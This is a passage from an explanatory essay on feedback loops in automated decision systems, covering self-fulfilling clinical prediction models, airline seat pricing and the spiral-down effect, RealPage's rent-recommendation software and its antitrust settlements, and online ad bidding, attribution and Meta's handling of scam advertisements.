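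Refitting the model removes even this warning. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 per cent predicted chance of survival. The model predicts 9 per cent for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital withholds ECMO from them and they die. After a refit, the model predicts 0 per cent. ECMO might later improve enough to save many such patients, but the hospital's records would never show it.

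All of these are constructed examples. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' proofs assume a single yes-or-no characteristic and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. Their simulations used no patient data, but they produced the effect without extreme treatment effects, and AUC rose by more than 0.1 in some cases. Doctors do withhold treatment on the basis of such predictions, though. One purpose of the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) argues that a prediction can also keep doctors from learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. If a patient would have died anyway, withdrawing treatment changes only how they die, but doctors can no longer tell that death from one they could have prevented.

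### Audits and rules up to 2026

Checking the label is now a recognised part of auditing a health model. A 2022 checklist, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, includes a check on whether a model's target is a suitable proxy for patients' needs or outcomes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested an auditing method on data from the cost study. With a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data, the method could identify the least biased of the three labels. Billing totals alone are not enough for this audit, because the auditor must compare patients' costs with a record of their illnesses.

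American policy initially focused on algorithms that use race or ethnicity as an input. In 2020, Congress asked a federal health research agency to review them, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. One such algorithm, a formula for kidney function, includes an adjustment for Black patients that makes their kidneys appear healthier and could restrict their access to transplants. A ban on using race as an input would fix that formula but would not have changed the cost score, which never used race.

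Guidance on monitoring has a similar gap. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency recommend checking models after deployment, but mainly for predictive performance. The radiotherapy model could pass a check based on AUC. Balcarcel and colleagues add that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting on prediction models, does not require developers to report how treatment prompted by a model might affect the model's later performance.

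Both groups favour testing a model as if it were a drug. In a cluster-randomised trial, some hospitals or teams use the model, others do not, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes. Such a trial would show that the radiotherapy policy is harmful, because more patients would die where doctors used the model. These trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Developers can instead build models that predict each patient's outcome with and without a treatment. This requires data from large, detailed trials, or records that include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes.

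*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests an easier precaution, which is to refit the model with less weight on outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced. A model could also learn from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. That works only while some doctors still overrule the score, and the patients they choose to treat may be fitter than the rest.

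## Revenue management for airline seats and apartment rents

Airlines and large landlords both practise revenue management, which means adjusting prices and availability to earn as much as possible from a fixed stock of seats or apartments. Revenue is close to what these firms want. An airline forecasting ticket sales can draw the wrong conclusions from faulty demand data, just as a hospital can when it refits a risk score on patients whose treatment the score has already changed. The airline itself loses money from this mistake, whereas tenants can lose even when a landlord's software works as intended.

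### Minimum fares from a linear program

Airlines sell seats on the same flight at several fares, and seat control is the task of deciding how many to sell at each. Suppose that an airline flies from Leeds to London and from London to Rome, with 100 seats on each flight. It forecasts that 80 people will pay £100 to fly only to London, 90 will pay £200 to fly only from London to Rome, and 60 will pay £250 for the whole journey. If it sells x, y and z of these tickets, the program is:

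maximise 100x + 200y + 250z
subject to x + z ≤ 100, y + z ≤ 100, x ≤ 80, y ≤ 90, z ≤ 60, and none below zero.

The best plan is to carry 80 passengers from Leeds to London, 80 from London to Rome and 20 from Leeds to Rome, which brings in £29,000. One more seat from London to Rome would bring in another £200 passenger, so its shadow price is £200. One more seat from Leeds to London would let the airline replace a London to Rome passenger who pays £200 with a Leeds to Rome passenger who pays £250, so its shadow price is £50.

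The airline can use these shadow prices as minimum acceptable fares. It should accept £60 for a seat to London, even though the usual fare is £100. It should refuse £240 for the whole journey, because the two seats are worth £250 to it.

### Littlewood's rule

The program treats each forecast as a certainty, but an airline has to sell its discount seats before it knows how many full-fare passengers will book. In 1972 Littlewood, of the British airline BOAC, proposed that an airline should accept a discount booking only if the fare exceeds what it could expect to earn by keeping the seat for a later full-fare passenger.

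Suppose that a flight has a £100 discount fare and a £400 full fare, that discount customers book first, and that full-fare demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If the airline protects seats for full-fare passengers, the 50th has about an even chance of selling, so it is worth about £200. The 60th has a 16 per cent chance and is worth about £63. The airline should keep protecting seats until the chance of selling the next one falls to 100/400, or a quarter, which happens at about 57 seats. Lecture slides from the University of Padua give the general formula:

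seats to protect = F⁻¹(1 − low fare/high fare)

F is the probability that full-fare demand is at or below a given number, so the formula gives the number that demand exceeds a quarter of the time. Reserving that many seats on a 100-seat plane leaves 43 for discount passengers. With many fares, an exact solution takes a lot of computation, so according to the slides airlines use shortcuts that apply Littlewood's rule to pairs of fares.

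The rule assumes that selling discount tickets does not affect demand for full-fare ones. This assumption was more plausible when discount tickets came with conditions that business travellers could not accept, such as a Saturday night away.

### The spiral-down effect

*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) studies what happens when this assumption is false. Some people who would have paid the full fare buy discount tickets if they can. The airline then records fewer full-fare sales, lowers its forecast and reserves fewer seats for full-fare passengers. That puts more discount tickets on sale, and still more people who would have paid the full fare buy them.

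Suppose that the forecast of 50 dates from a time when the airline sold only full-fare tickets. It now introduces the discount, every discount ticket sells, and half of them go to people who would have paid £400. If the airline protects y seats, it sells 100 − y discount tickets, and the average number of people left to pay the full fare is

50 − (100 − y)/2 = y/2.

The airline takes this as its new estimate of full-fare demand. If it still assumes a standard deviation of 10, Littlewood's rule adds a margin of 6.7 seats, so the next protection level is y/2 + 6.7.

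| Round | Seats protected | Discount tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 43 | 28 | £15,700 |
| 2 | 35 | 65 | 18 | £13,500 |
| 3 | 24 | 76 | 12 | £12,400 |
| 4 | 19 | 81 | 9 | £11,900 |
| 5 | 16 | 84 | 8 | £11,600 |
| Eventually | 13 | 87 | 7 | £11,300 |

In the first round the airline would have expected to earn about £23,700, compared with £20,000 without the discount. If it also re-estimated the standard deviation from its sales, the protection level would keep falling below 13 seats. Full-fare sales always lie between zero and the protection level, y, so their standard deviation cannot exceed y/2, and each protection level is at most 84 per cent of the one before. Eventually the airline would sell almost every seat for £100.

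The forecasts become more accurate as the losses grow. In the first round the airline expects 50 full-fare customers and gets 28. By the end it expects seven and gets seven, so comparing forecasts with sales would not reveal the problem.

Sales understate demand when a fare sells out, and airlines can correct for this. That correction would not stop the spiral here, because the customers missing from full-fare sales bought discount tickets while full-fare seats were still available. In a shorter conference paper of the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello note that the effect can occur whether or not sales data are cut off by a fare selling out.

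Passengers benefit from the airline's mistake. In the last row, about 93 people fly instead of 50, and most of those who would have paid £400 pay £100. The benefit lasts only as long as the airline keeps flying the route at that revenue.

### Correcting the forecast

To stop the spiral, the airline has to estimate how many people would pay the full fare if the discount were unavailable. It can record which fares were on offer at each sale and account for them in its forecasts. A customer-choice model goes further and estimates the probability that a customer buys each fare, or none, from any set on offer.

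In the example, such a model would show that half of the discount customers would otherwise have paid £400. Each discount ticket therefore brings in £100 but loses an average of £200 in full-fare sales, so the airline should not sell any. Airlines can enter these net values instead of the fares in their existing seat-control software.

The adjustment is smaller if fewer customers would switch. Suppose that one in ten customers who are refused a discount ticket buys a full-fare one. Refusing a customer is then worth an average of £40 immediately, plus a 90 per cent chance of still having the seat to sell later. This matches the £100 discount fare when the chance of a later sale is one in six, rather than one in four, so the airline should protect about 60 seats instead of 57.

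An airline that always offers the discount has no record of how flights sell without it. It could find out by withholding the discount on randomly chosen flights, much as an observer of Friedman's thermostat could set the heating at random for a week. In the example, those flights would sell about 50 full-fare tickets each, and the error would be obvious within a season.

The correction that restores the airline's revenue makes some passengers worse off. About 43 of the people who fly in the last row of the table would pay £100 but not £400. If the airline stops selling the discount fare, they stay at home even though half the plane is empty.

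### How RealPage's software recommended rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells landlords software that recommends rents. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued it, and in January 2025 they added six landlords to the case. The amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), describes a commercial pricing system in unusual detail and often quotes company documents, but RealPage settled before any trial could test the allegations.

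According to the complaint, landlords that used RealPage's main products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), shared data with RealPage every night. The data included the rent on each lease after discounts, its length, and how many people had visited or applied. They also covered renewals, whose rents landlords do not advertise. RealPage collected similar data through its other products. In all, it had data on more than 16 million apartments, although YieldStar and AIRM priced only about 3 million.

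The software worked on one floor plan (a group of similar apartments in a building) at a time. Each night it forecast how many of those apartments would become vacant and how many people would apply. If leasing was ahead of or behind the forecast, it recommended a change in rent. It could also recommend a change when supply and demand were in balance, if competitors' rents had moved. It calculated the size of the change by estimating how many leases the building would gain or lose at each rent, using data from the building and its competitors.

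The next morning a property manager could accept the recommendation, keep the old rent or set a different one. Managers could accept many recommendations at once, but had to give a written reason for each one they rejected. If a RealPage adviser disagreed with the reason, the dispute went to the manager's boss. Landlords could also let the software apply changes automatically, within default limits of 3 per cent a day and 8 per cent a week.

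It is hard to tell how closely landlords followed the recommendations. From 2017 to mid-2023, 40 to 50 per cent of final rents for new leases were within 1 per cent of the recommended figure, and more than 85 per cent were within 5 per cent. The second figure is weak evidence that they followed them, because a recommendation that differs only slightly from yesterday's rent will be within 5 per cent of most rents a manager might have chosen anyway. However, the software also used competitors' data to adjust the prices of individual apartments after the manager had set the floor plan's rent, so rejecting every recommendation would not have removed those data from the price.

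Landlords that used RealPage's advisers agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy. Suppose a landlord has ten apartments to let and can fill all ten at $1,500 a month, nine at $1,700 or seven at $1,900. If it maximises revenue instead of occupancy, it charges $1,700 rather than $1,500, which raises its monthly revenue from $15,000 to $15,300 but leaves one apartment empty.

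Several rules, which RealPage called guardrails, overrode the ordinary calculation:

- The software never recommended a rent below the lowest in a smoothed range of competitors' rents, but it could go above the highest.
- If it predicted that a building would miss its occupancy target, it lowered the target and maximised revenue from the smaller number of leases. RealPage called this "revenue protection", and landlords could not turn it off.
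- When a floor plan reached its target, the software recommended the highest rent that any competitor charged, even if some apartments were still empty.
- If the best rent for today would earn more than yesterday's, the software recommended it, in some cases with a cap of 5 per cent on the increase. If the best rent would earn less, the software recommended the recent average instead.

In June 2023 a landlord with too many empty apartments complained that something in the model was "broken" because rents were not falling much. RealPage explained that the model predicted more revenue from leasing "fewer units at higher prices". The landlord wanted a fuller building, so the software was optimising for something that even its customer had not asked for.

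The complaint also describes a feedback effect, in which rents rise because competitors' rents have risen. Suppose all the buildings in an area use the software, and each adds half of its competitors' average increase to its own rent. If a change in demand justifies a $20 increase, rents rise by a further $10, then $5, and so on, for a total of $40. The same process would double a decrease if the guardrails did not limit decreases. If every landlord followed the software's recommendations, the lowest rent in the area could hardly come down.

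### Three reasons why rents might rise

If rents rise after landlords adopt the software, pooled data may not be the cause. A landlord who reviews rents once a year will charge too little in a boom and too much in a slump. Software that updates rents every night corrects both mistakes, so tenants pay more in a boom and less in a slump, and outdated rents leave fewer apartments empty.

A revenue objective can also raise rents without any contact between landlords, as in the move from $1,500 to $1,700. A landlord can benefit from keeping an apartment vacant for the same reason an airline protects a seat. Renting the apartment out for a year today gives up the chance of a tenant who would pay more next month.

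Pooled data can raise rents further if landlords who share it stop undercutting each other. In the example, a landlord that charges $1,900 lets only seven apartments because some tenants go to cheaper buildings nearby. If those buildings also charge $1,900, fewer tenants have a reason to leave, and the landlord might let nine. It would then collect $17,100, so $1,900 would become the best rent. But shared data could also change rents by helping each landlord predict demand. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), sets out to separate these two effects and points out that information sharing can change prices without collusion.

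The guardrails are the hardest part of the complaint to explain without coordination. A landlord acting alone would have no reason to reject a rent cut that its own software had calculated to be best. A designer who distrusted daily forecasts would have as much reason to limit sudden increases as sudden cuts.

### Estimates of the effect on rents

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) compares buildings whose managers used pricing software with those whose managers did not. The data are yearly rents and occupancy in the 50 largest American rental markets from 2005 to 2019, covering 37,216 buildings in the final year. Calder-Wang and Kim used archived industry surveys, press releases and company websites to work out which managers used the software and when they started. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used it.

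The possible explanations predict different patterns. Calder-Wang and Kim made the predictions for faster response and coordination. The last entry for the revenue objective is also theirs, and it assumes that landlords previously charged too little in order to keep their buildings full.

| Explanation | Users compared with non-users in a slump | Users compared with non-users in a boom | Users' results where more neighbours use the software |
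|---|---|---|---|
| Faster response | Lower rents, fuller buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Rents and occupancy rise or fall together |
| Revenue objective | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Rents and occupancy both rise |
| Coordination | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Rents rise, occupancy falls |

From 2008 to 2010, during the recession, landlords who used the software charged lower rents than non-users in similar buildings in the same city, and filled more of their apartments. From 2014 to 2016, during the recovery, they charged more and had more vacancies. The recession result is strong evidence that the software helped landlords respond faster to demand, and tenants in those buildings benefited at the time.

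This finding may be compatible with the Justice Department's claim that the software resisted rent cuts, because the two largely concern different periods. The study ends in 2019, before RealPage launched AIRM, and the complaint's examples of revenue protection date from 2022 and 2023. The study also compares users with landlords who were slow to cut rents, so users could have cut rents more than those landlords did but less than they would have under full competition.

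Calder-Wang and Kim also found that users charged higher rents and had more vacancies where more of their neighbours used the same software. Neighbours' use of a different company's software had no clear effect. Neither faster response nor a revenue objective predicts this pattern, but higher costs in those neighbourhoods could produce it.

To account for costs, they built a model of renters' choices in ten cities to estimate how many tenants a building would lose to each competitor if it raised its rent. From this they calculated the markup over cost that each building would charge under two theories: that it maximised its own profit, or that all users of the same software maximised their combined profit. The two theories imply different costs. Under the correct theory, unexplained changes in those costs should be unrelated to certain outside variables, and the test measures which theory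 comes closer to meeting that condition.

For the years before RealPage bought its main rival in 2017, the joint-profit model fitted better, both for users of RealPage's YieldStar and for users of the rival product, Lease Rent Options (LRO). Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant sign of coordination between the two groups, and their test for the merged company was inconclusive. They estimated that the difference between the two markups averaged $25 per apartment per month in 2019. They reported a total of about $1.5 billion a year across 4.2 million apartments, although $25 a month for that many apartments comes to only $1.26 billion a year.

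The test compares two theories and does not observe landlords agreeing on anything. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms and say they cannot explain how the coordination arises. The result for LRO bears on that question. According to the complaint, LRO relied mainly on competitor information that landlords typed in themselves, often from public websites, though some got it directly from competitors. If LRO's users also priced as a group, RealPage's pool of private lease data may not have been necessary for the effect.

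President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers estimated a larger figure, $3.8 billion for 2023, in the White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). It estimated that landlords used RealPage's algorithms to price nearly one in four apartments in multifamily buildings, and it tried to separate the cost of coordination from any benefit of faster pricing. A student site, the UC Berkeley School of Information's *How Algorithmic Collusion in Rent Pricing Works*, gives the same total and a rent increase of roughly 4 per cent, or more than $800 a year for the same apartment.

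The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) bases its method on two elasticities, which give the percentage change in demand when rent rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity is −4.79 if only one building raises its rent, because tenants can move next door, and −1.93 if all buildings do. The Council assumed that the elasticity facing the software's users changes linearly from −4.79 to −1.93 as more landlords use it.

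A simplified calculation shows how this raises rents. In standard pricing theory, a landlord's most profitable markup, as a share of the rent, is 1 divided by the size of the elasticity of demand. For one building acting alone, the elasticity is −4.79, so the markup is 21 per cent. If a quarter of apartments use the software, the elasticity is about −4.08 and the markup is 24.5 per cent. With the same costs, the rent is just under 5 per cent higher.

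This method assumes that users coordinate and calculates what that would cost, so it cannot show that they do coordinate. The Council also acknowledges that its elasticities do not change with the level of rents or with how landlords outside the group respond. Both elasticities come from a 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, so the Council's figure does not independently support theirs. The $25 estimate has better evidence behind it, but that evidence covers only the older software.

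### RealPage's defence and the settlements

RealPage denies wrongdoing. In answers that Calder-Wang and Kim quote, it says that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than a competitor's rents, and that it uses combined, anonymous data to help estimate how tenants respond to price changes. Landlords may follow, change or ignore its recommendations. The original complaint alleged that each landlord had agreed to share its data with RealPage, and to some extent to use the results, knowing that competitors did the same. The law firm Clifford Chance (2024) noted that the complaint did not expressly allege an agreement on price between RealPage and any landlord or among the landlords.

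RealPage also said its products worked basically as they had when the Justice Department reviewed them some years earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo's RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint, according to which RealPage changed the rule for floor plans that had reached their target in 2022, so that it used competitors' highest rent instead of the building's own highest recent rent.

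Landlords argue that the market already limits what they can charge. The Apartment Association of Metro Denver's *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing* points out that landlords can never recover the rent for a day an apartment stands empty, and that the programs recommend lower rents when apartments stay vacant. The recession figures support this, but revenue protection worked in the opposite direction.

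Tenants have also sued RealPage and its customers. American courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal even without proof of harm. They judge other arrangements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the effects on competition. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) reports that courts have disagreed about which approach suits pricing software. The court in the tenants' case chose the rule of reason because landlords had joined the alleged scheme at different times, did not communicate directly and kept some control over their rents, and nothing in the scheme enforced compliance. Under that rule, estimates of the effect on rents matter much more to the outcome.

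RealPage and the Justice Department agreed a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms. With narrow exceptions, the software may no longer use competitors' private data to calculate a rent. RealPage may still train its models on such data, but only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from current leases. If the software lets rents rise above a ceiling, it must let them fall below the floor by the same percentage, which each landlord chooses. RealPage may not artificially lower the number of apartments a building aims to let, which rules out revenue protection as the complaint describes it. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the judgment lasts for seven, though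 the Justice Department can end it after four.

Multifamily Executive's *RealPage, DOJ Reach Settlement Over Revenue Management Software* reports that RealPage paid no penalty and admitted nothing. RealPage's lawyer welcomed the Justice Department's willingness to "bless the legality" of changes the company had already made or planned.

The landlords have settled one by one. The Justice Department's list of court filings, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*, shows proposed settlements with Cortland in January 2025, Greystar in August and LivCor in December. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 apartments, also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports that LivCor agreed to pay nine states the same amount and that a judge approved the deal in June 2026. In July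 2026 the Justice Department (2026) filed a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge that bars the company from using other parties' private data in any pricing software of its own, even for training. PRIA's *Feds Bust Rental Giants for Secret Price-Fixing Scheme* lists another proposed judgment, with Pinnacle, in 2026.

A case about hotels suggests why private data became the focus of these settlements. In 2023, in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests sued the software company Cendyn and several hotel operators on the Las Vegas Strip, arguing that the hotels' use of the same pricing software had raised room rates. A federal judge in Nevada dismissed the case in 2024, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal in August 2025, holding that competitors do not restrain trade merely by each buying the same software. The hotels did not have to follow the software's price recommendations,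 and the guests did not claim that it passed one hotel's confidential information to another.

Some critics think a rule about private data doesn't address the problem. Common Dreams quotes Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the campaign group American Economic Liberties Project, calling the RealPage settlement a "sham" because landlords can also fix prices using public data. The LRO result gives this objection some support. If landlords using that software charged higher markups without a shared pool of private leases, removing the pool may not bring rents down to a competitive level. Repeating Calder-Wang and Kim's comparison on rents set under the new rules could test this.

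The settlement also leaves the revenue objective in place. A landlord that uses only its own records can still charge $1,700 and keep one of ten apartments empty without breaking any of the settlement's terms. Tenants' main protection against that rent is a cheaper building nearby.

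## Online advertising: bidding, attribution and scam advertisements

Whenever someone opens a feed or searches the web, one program auctions the advertising space and others bid for it within a fraction of a second. Unlike a property manager, who can reject the rent that software recommends, an advertiser has no time to check each bid. The advertiser instead sets a budget and a goal in advance, and a feedback loop controls the spending.

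The loop can harm both advertisers and users. Advertisers waste money if they base their bids on a misleading measure of what their ads achieve. Users can lose money to fraudulent ads that bring the platform the revenue it seeks.

### Keeping to a budget

*A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) describes a LinkedIn campaign with a budget of $1,000, aimed at machine-learning engineers. Each time one of these engineers opens the site, the campaign competes for a place in the feed with other campaigns aimed at the same person. The auction ranks ads by their bids and their quality, which usually means the predicted probability of a click. In a second-price auction, the winner pays what the runner-up bid.

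If the bids are too high, the campaign may use up its daily budget by mid-morning and miss better opportunities later. If they are too low, much of the budget goes unspent. Pacing software therefore multiplies every bid by the same number and adjusts that number during the day, often with a PID controller.

CyberAgent, a Japanese advertising agency, updates its multiplier every hour, as Moriwaki, Hayakawa and colleagues (2020) explain in *Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System*. The error is the remaining budget per remaining hour, minus the amount spent in the last hour. With only the proportional term, the rule is

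new multiplier = old multiplier × exp(k × error)

Suppose the plan is to spend $100 an hour, the campaign spent $120 in the last hour, and k is 0.005. The error is −20, and exp(−0.1) is about 0.905, so every bid falls by about 10 per cent. A $2 bid becomes $1.81. If spending falls in proportion to the bids and the plan stays at $100, the next three hours cost about $109, $104 and $102.

Spending may respond much more strongly than that, because a slightly lower bid can lose many close auctions. If each 1 per cent cut in bids reduced spending by about 5 per cent, the same controller would spend $73 in the next hour, then $144, then $48, and the swings would keep growing.

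Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had this problem with campaigns that combined small budgets with large audiences. *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (Apparaju, Niu and Qi, 2025) describes several attempts to fix it. A controller that reacted more strongly to errors increased the gap between actual and planned spending by 88 per cent. Averaging the spending figures over 20 rounds made the gap 173 per cent larger than under the existing system, because it delayed every correction. A version that made smaller adjustments reduced the gap by 13 per cent, but some campaigns took nearly half a day to reach the planned spending rate.

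### A second controller for the cost of a click

Many advertisers also limit their average cost per click. They ultimately want sales, but sales are rare and arrive late, so the cost of a click serves as a quick proxy for how well a campaign is doing. Yang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Bid Optimization by Multivariable Control in Display Advertising*, treat the two limits as part of a linear program. For each opportunity to show an ad, let w be the price, c the probability of a click, and s the probability that a click leads to a sale. Let x be 1 if the campaign buys the opportunity and 0 if it does not. With a budget of B and a limit of C per click, the program is:

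maximise the sum of x·c·s
subject to the sum of x·w ≤ B, and the sum of x·w ≤ C times the sum of x·c.

Let p be the shadow price of the budget and q the shadow price of the cost-per-click limit. An opportunity brings c·s expected sales. It uses w of the budget, which could have produced p·w sales elsewhere. It also uses w − C·c of the room under the second limit, which is worth q(w − C·c) sales. The campaign should buy the opportunity if

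c·s ≥ p·w + q(w − C·c), or equivalently w ≤ c × (s + q·C)/(p + q).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the best bid, because in a second-price auction a campaign that bids this amount wins exactly the opportunities worth buying. The fraction (s + q·C)/(p + q) is the bid per click.

If the cost-per-click limit has no effect, q is zero and the bid per click is s/p. The pacing multiplier is therefore 1/p, so a controller that cuts bids by 10 per cent raises its estimate of the budget's shadow price by about 11 per cent. Suppose p is 0.02, which means an extra $50 would buy one more sale, and the limit is $1 per click. The table shows the bid per click when q is zero and when q is 0.02.

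| Chance that a click leads to a sale | Bid per click, q = 0 | Bid per click, q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0.50 |
| 1% | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| 2% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 3% | $1.50 | $1.25 |

Raising q lowers the bids above $1 and raises those below it. The campaign now offers 50 cents for a click that will never lead to a sale, because cheap clicks bring down the average cost and let the campaign buy expensive clicks that may produce sales. This is the right decision given the limit on the average. An advertiser who judged the campaign by its average cost per click would be paying for worthless clicks to improve that figure.

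Calculating p and q exactly would require knowing the day's auctions in advance. Yang and colleagues instead use two PID controllers to find them. One raises p when the campaign spends faster than planned, and the other raises q when clicks cost more than the limit. Each treats the other's effects as an outside disturbance.

In simulations based on 40 campaigns from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, the two controllers obtained on average 89 per cent of the value possible with perfect hindsight. Adding a step that anticipated the controllers' effects on each other raised this to 93 per cent. Three older methods obtained between 36 and 71 per cent. Yang and colleagues counted predicted sales as real ones to keep prediction errors out of the comparison, so their results show how well the controllers would spend money if the predictions were right.

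### Sales that would have happened anyway

The controllers do not take into account what a click or a sale is worth. If a faulty model doubled every predicted chance of a sale, both shadow prices would double and every bid would stay the same. Overstating the effect of all ads by the same proportion therefore does not change who sees them, though it may lead the advertiser to set a bigger budget. Errors that are larger for some people than for others do change whom the budget is spent on.

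Attribution commonly creates such errors. An advertiser attributes a sale to an ad if the buyer saw or clicked the ad beforehand, whether or not the ad made a difference. Suppose that a regular customer has a 10 per cent chance of buying without an ad and 10.5 per cent with one, while a new customer's chances are 1 and 3 per cent. If 1,000 people of each kind see the ad, the advertiser attributes 105 sales to it among the regulars and 30 among the new customers. The ad caused only five of the sales to regulars and 20 of the sales to new customers. Software that bids on attributed sales will offer three and a half times as much to reach a regular customer as to reach a new one, when it should offer a quarter as much.

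As the budget moves towards regular customers, attributed sales per dollar rise and the campaign appears to be improving.

Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, measured the size of this error at eBay, the online marketplace, by switching off its search ads. Some of these ads appeared when people searched for eBay by name. When eBay stopped paying for them on some search engines, 99.5 per cent of the lost clicks came through the free search results instead. For searches that did not name eBay, the company switched off its ads in randomly chosen parts of the United States and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. The experiment gave a very different result from estimates based on ordinary sales records:

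| Method | Return on advertising | Extra revenue per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records, no adjustment | 4,173% | $42.73 |
| Sales records, adjusted for region and date | 1,632% | $17.32 |
| Experiment | −63% | $0.37 |

The sales records were misleading because people search more when they already intend to buy. Sales and spending on search ads therefore rise together even if the ads have no effect. Adjusting for region and date removed some of this confounding, but the estimate was still far too high. The experimental figure is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −124 to −3 per cent, but almost any value in that range means eBay was losing money on the ads.

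The ads influenced people who were new to eBay or seldom used it, but most of the money went on frequent customers, whose purchases the ads did not change. The study measured only short-term sales. A little-known shop that ranks low in the free results could well get more from search ads than eBay did.

The metric that failed was eBay's own, and eBay bore the cost, so it had a strong reason to correct the mistake once it knew. The search engines had been paid for those clicks and had much less reason to look for it.

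### Bidding on lift

An advertiser can instead bid on lift, the chance of a sale with the ad minus the chance without it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the ad, so a model has to estimate lift by comparing similar people who saw the ad different numbers of times. The records are biased because they contain mostly people for whom the old system bid high enough to win.

Moriwaki and colleagues correct for this by weighting each record by one divided by the estimated probability that a similar person would have seen the ad that many times. If one kind of customer had an 80 per cent chance of seeing the ad and another had a 10 per cent chance, each person of the second kind who saw it counts eight times as much as each person of the first kind who did. The method fails for people the old system never reached, because it has no records of them to weight. It also requires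 records of whatever influenced both the bids and the sales.

CyberAgent tested lift bidding in June 2020 on a campaign to promote a Japanese electronics retailer's app and bring people into its shops. The lift system bid for about 467,000 randomly assigned users, and a conventional system bid for 3.3 million. Moriwaki and colleagues report that the lift system showed ads to 71 per cent more of its users and got 46 per cent fewer clicks per user. Shop visits per user were almost the same in both groups, but the lift system's advertising cost per visit was 30 per cent of the conventional system's.

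This is strong evidence that the advertiser had been overpaying, but weaker evidence that the new ads brought anyone into a shop. No group went without ads, and the visit counts include people who would have come anyway. Even if neither system had any effect, visits would have been about equal and the cheaper system would have had the lower cost per visit.

Part of the saving came from avoiding competition. Most rival systems bid on expected clicks or sales, which drives up the price of reaching people who are already likely to buy. If every advertiser bid on lift, they would compete for the same persuadable people and the saving would probably shrink. The older method may have lasted because many agencies charge by the click, so a system that achieves the same sales with half the clicks could reduce their income.

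### Scam advertisements at Meta

Measuring lift accurately would not protect the people who see the ads. An ad for a fraudulent investment scheme may have a large lift, because the victims would not have sent money without seeing it.

The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the agency's 2025 investigation of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns almost all its revenue from advertising. According to internal documents Reuters reviewed, Meta projected in late 2024 that 10.1 per cent of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that its users saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud, which alone brought in about $7 billion a year.

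The larger figure covers illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products as well as fraud. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called it "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later arrived at a lower figure, but declined to give it.

Meta's software estimated how likely each advertiser was to be committing fraud, and the company banned an advertiser only if the estimate was at least 95 per cent. Banning 20 advertisers at exactly 95 per cent would, on average, remove 19 scammers and one honest business. The threshold is therefore right only if wrongly banning one honest advertiser does as much harm as leaving 19 scammers in place. Meta may not have calculated this ratio, but any threshold implies one. Other rules were also lenient. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and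 some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes.

Meta made suspected scammers below the threshold pay more to win an auction, an arrangement it called "penalty bids". Suppose the auction counts only two-thirds of a suspect's bid, and the best rival bids $6 for a thousand views. The suspect now has to bid $9 to match the rival, and pays about $9 instead of $6 if it wins. A scammer who can afford only $8 drops out, while one who can afford $10 stays, and Meta keeps the extra money. The penalty would therefore tend to remove the least profitable scams and leave those that take the most from their victims.

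Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said that in tests, scam reports fell and total advertising revenue fell slightly. If so, the penalty reduced fraud, and Meta did not profit from it overall.

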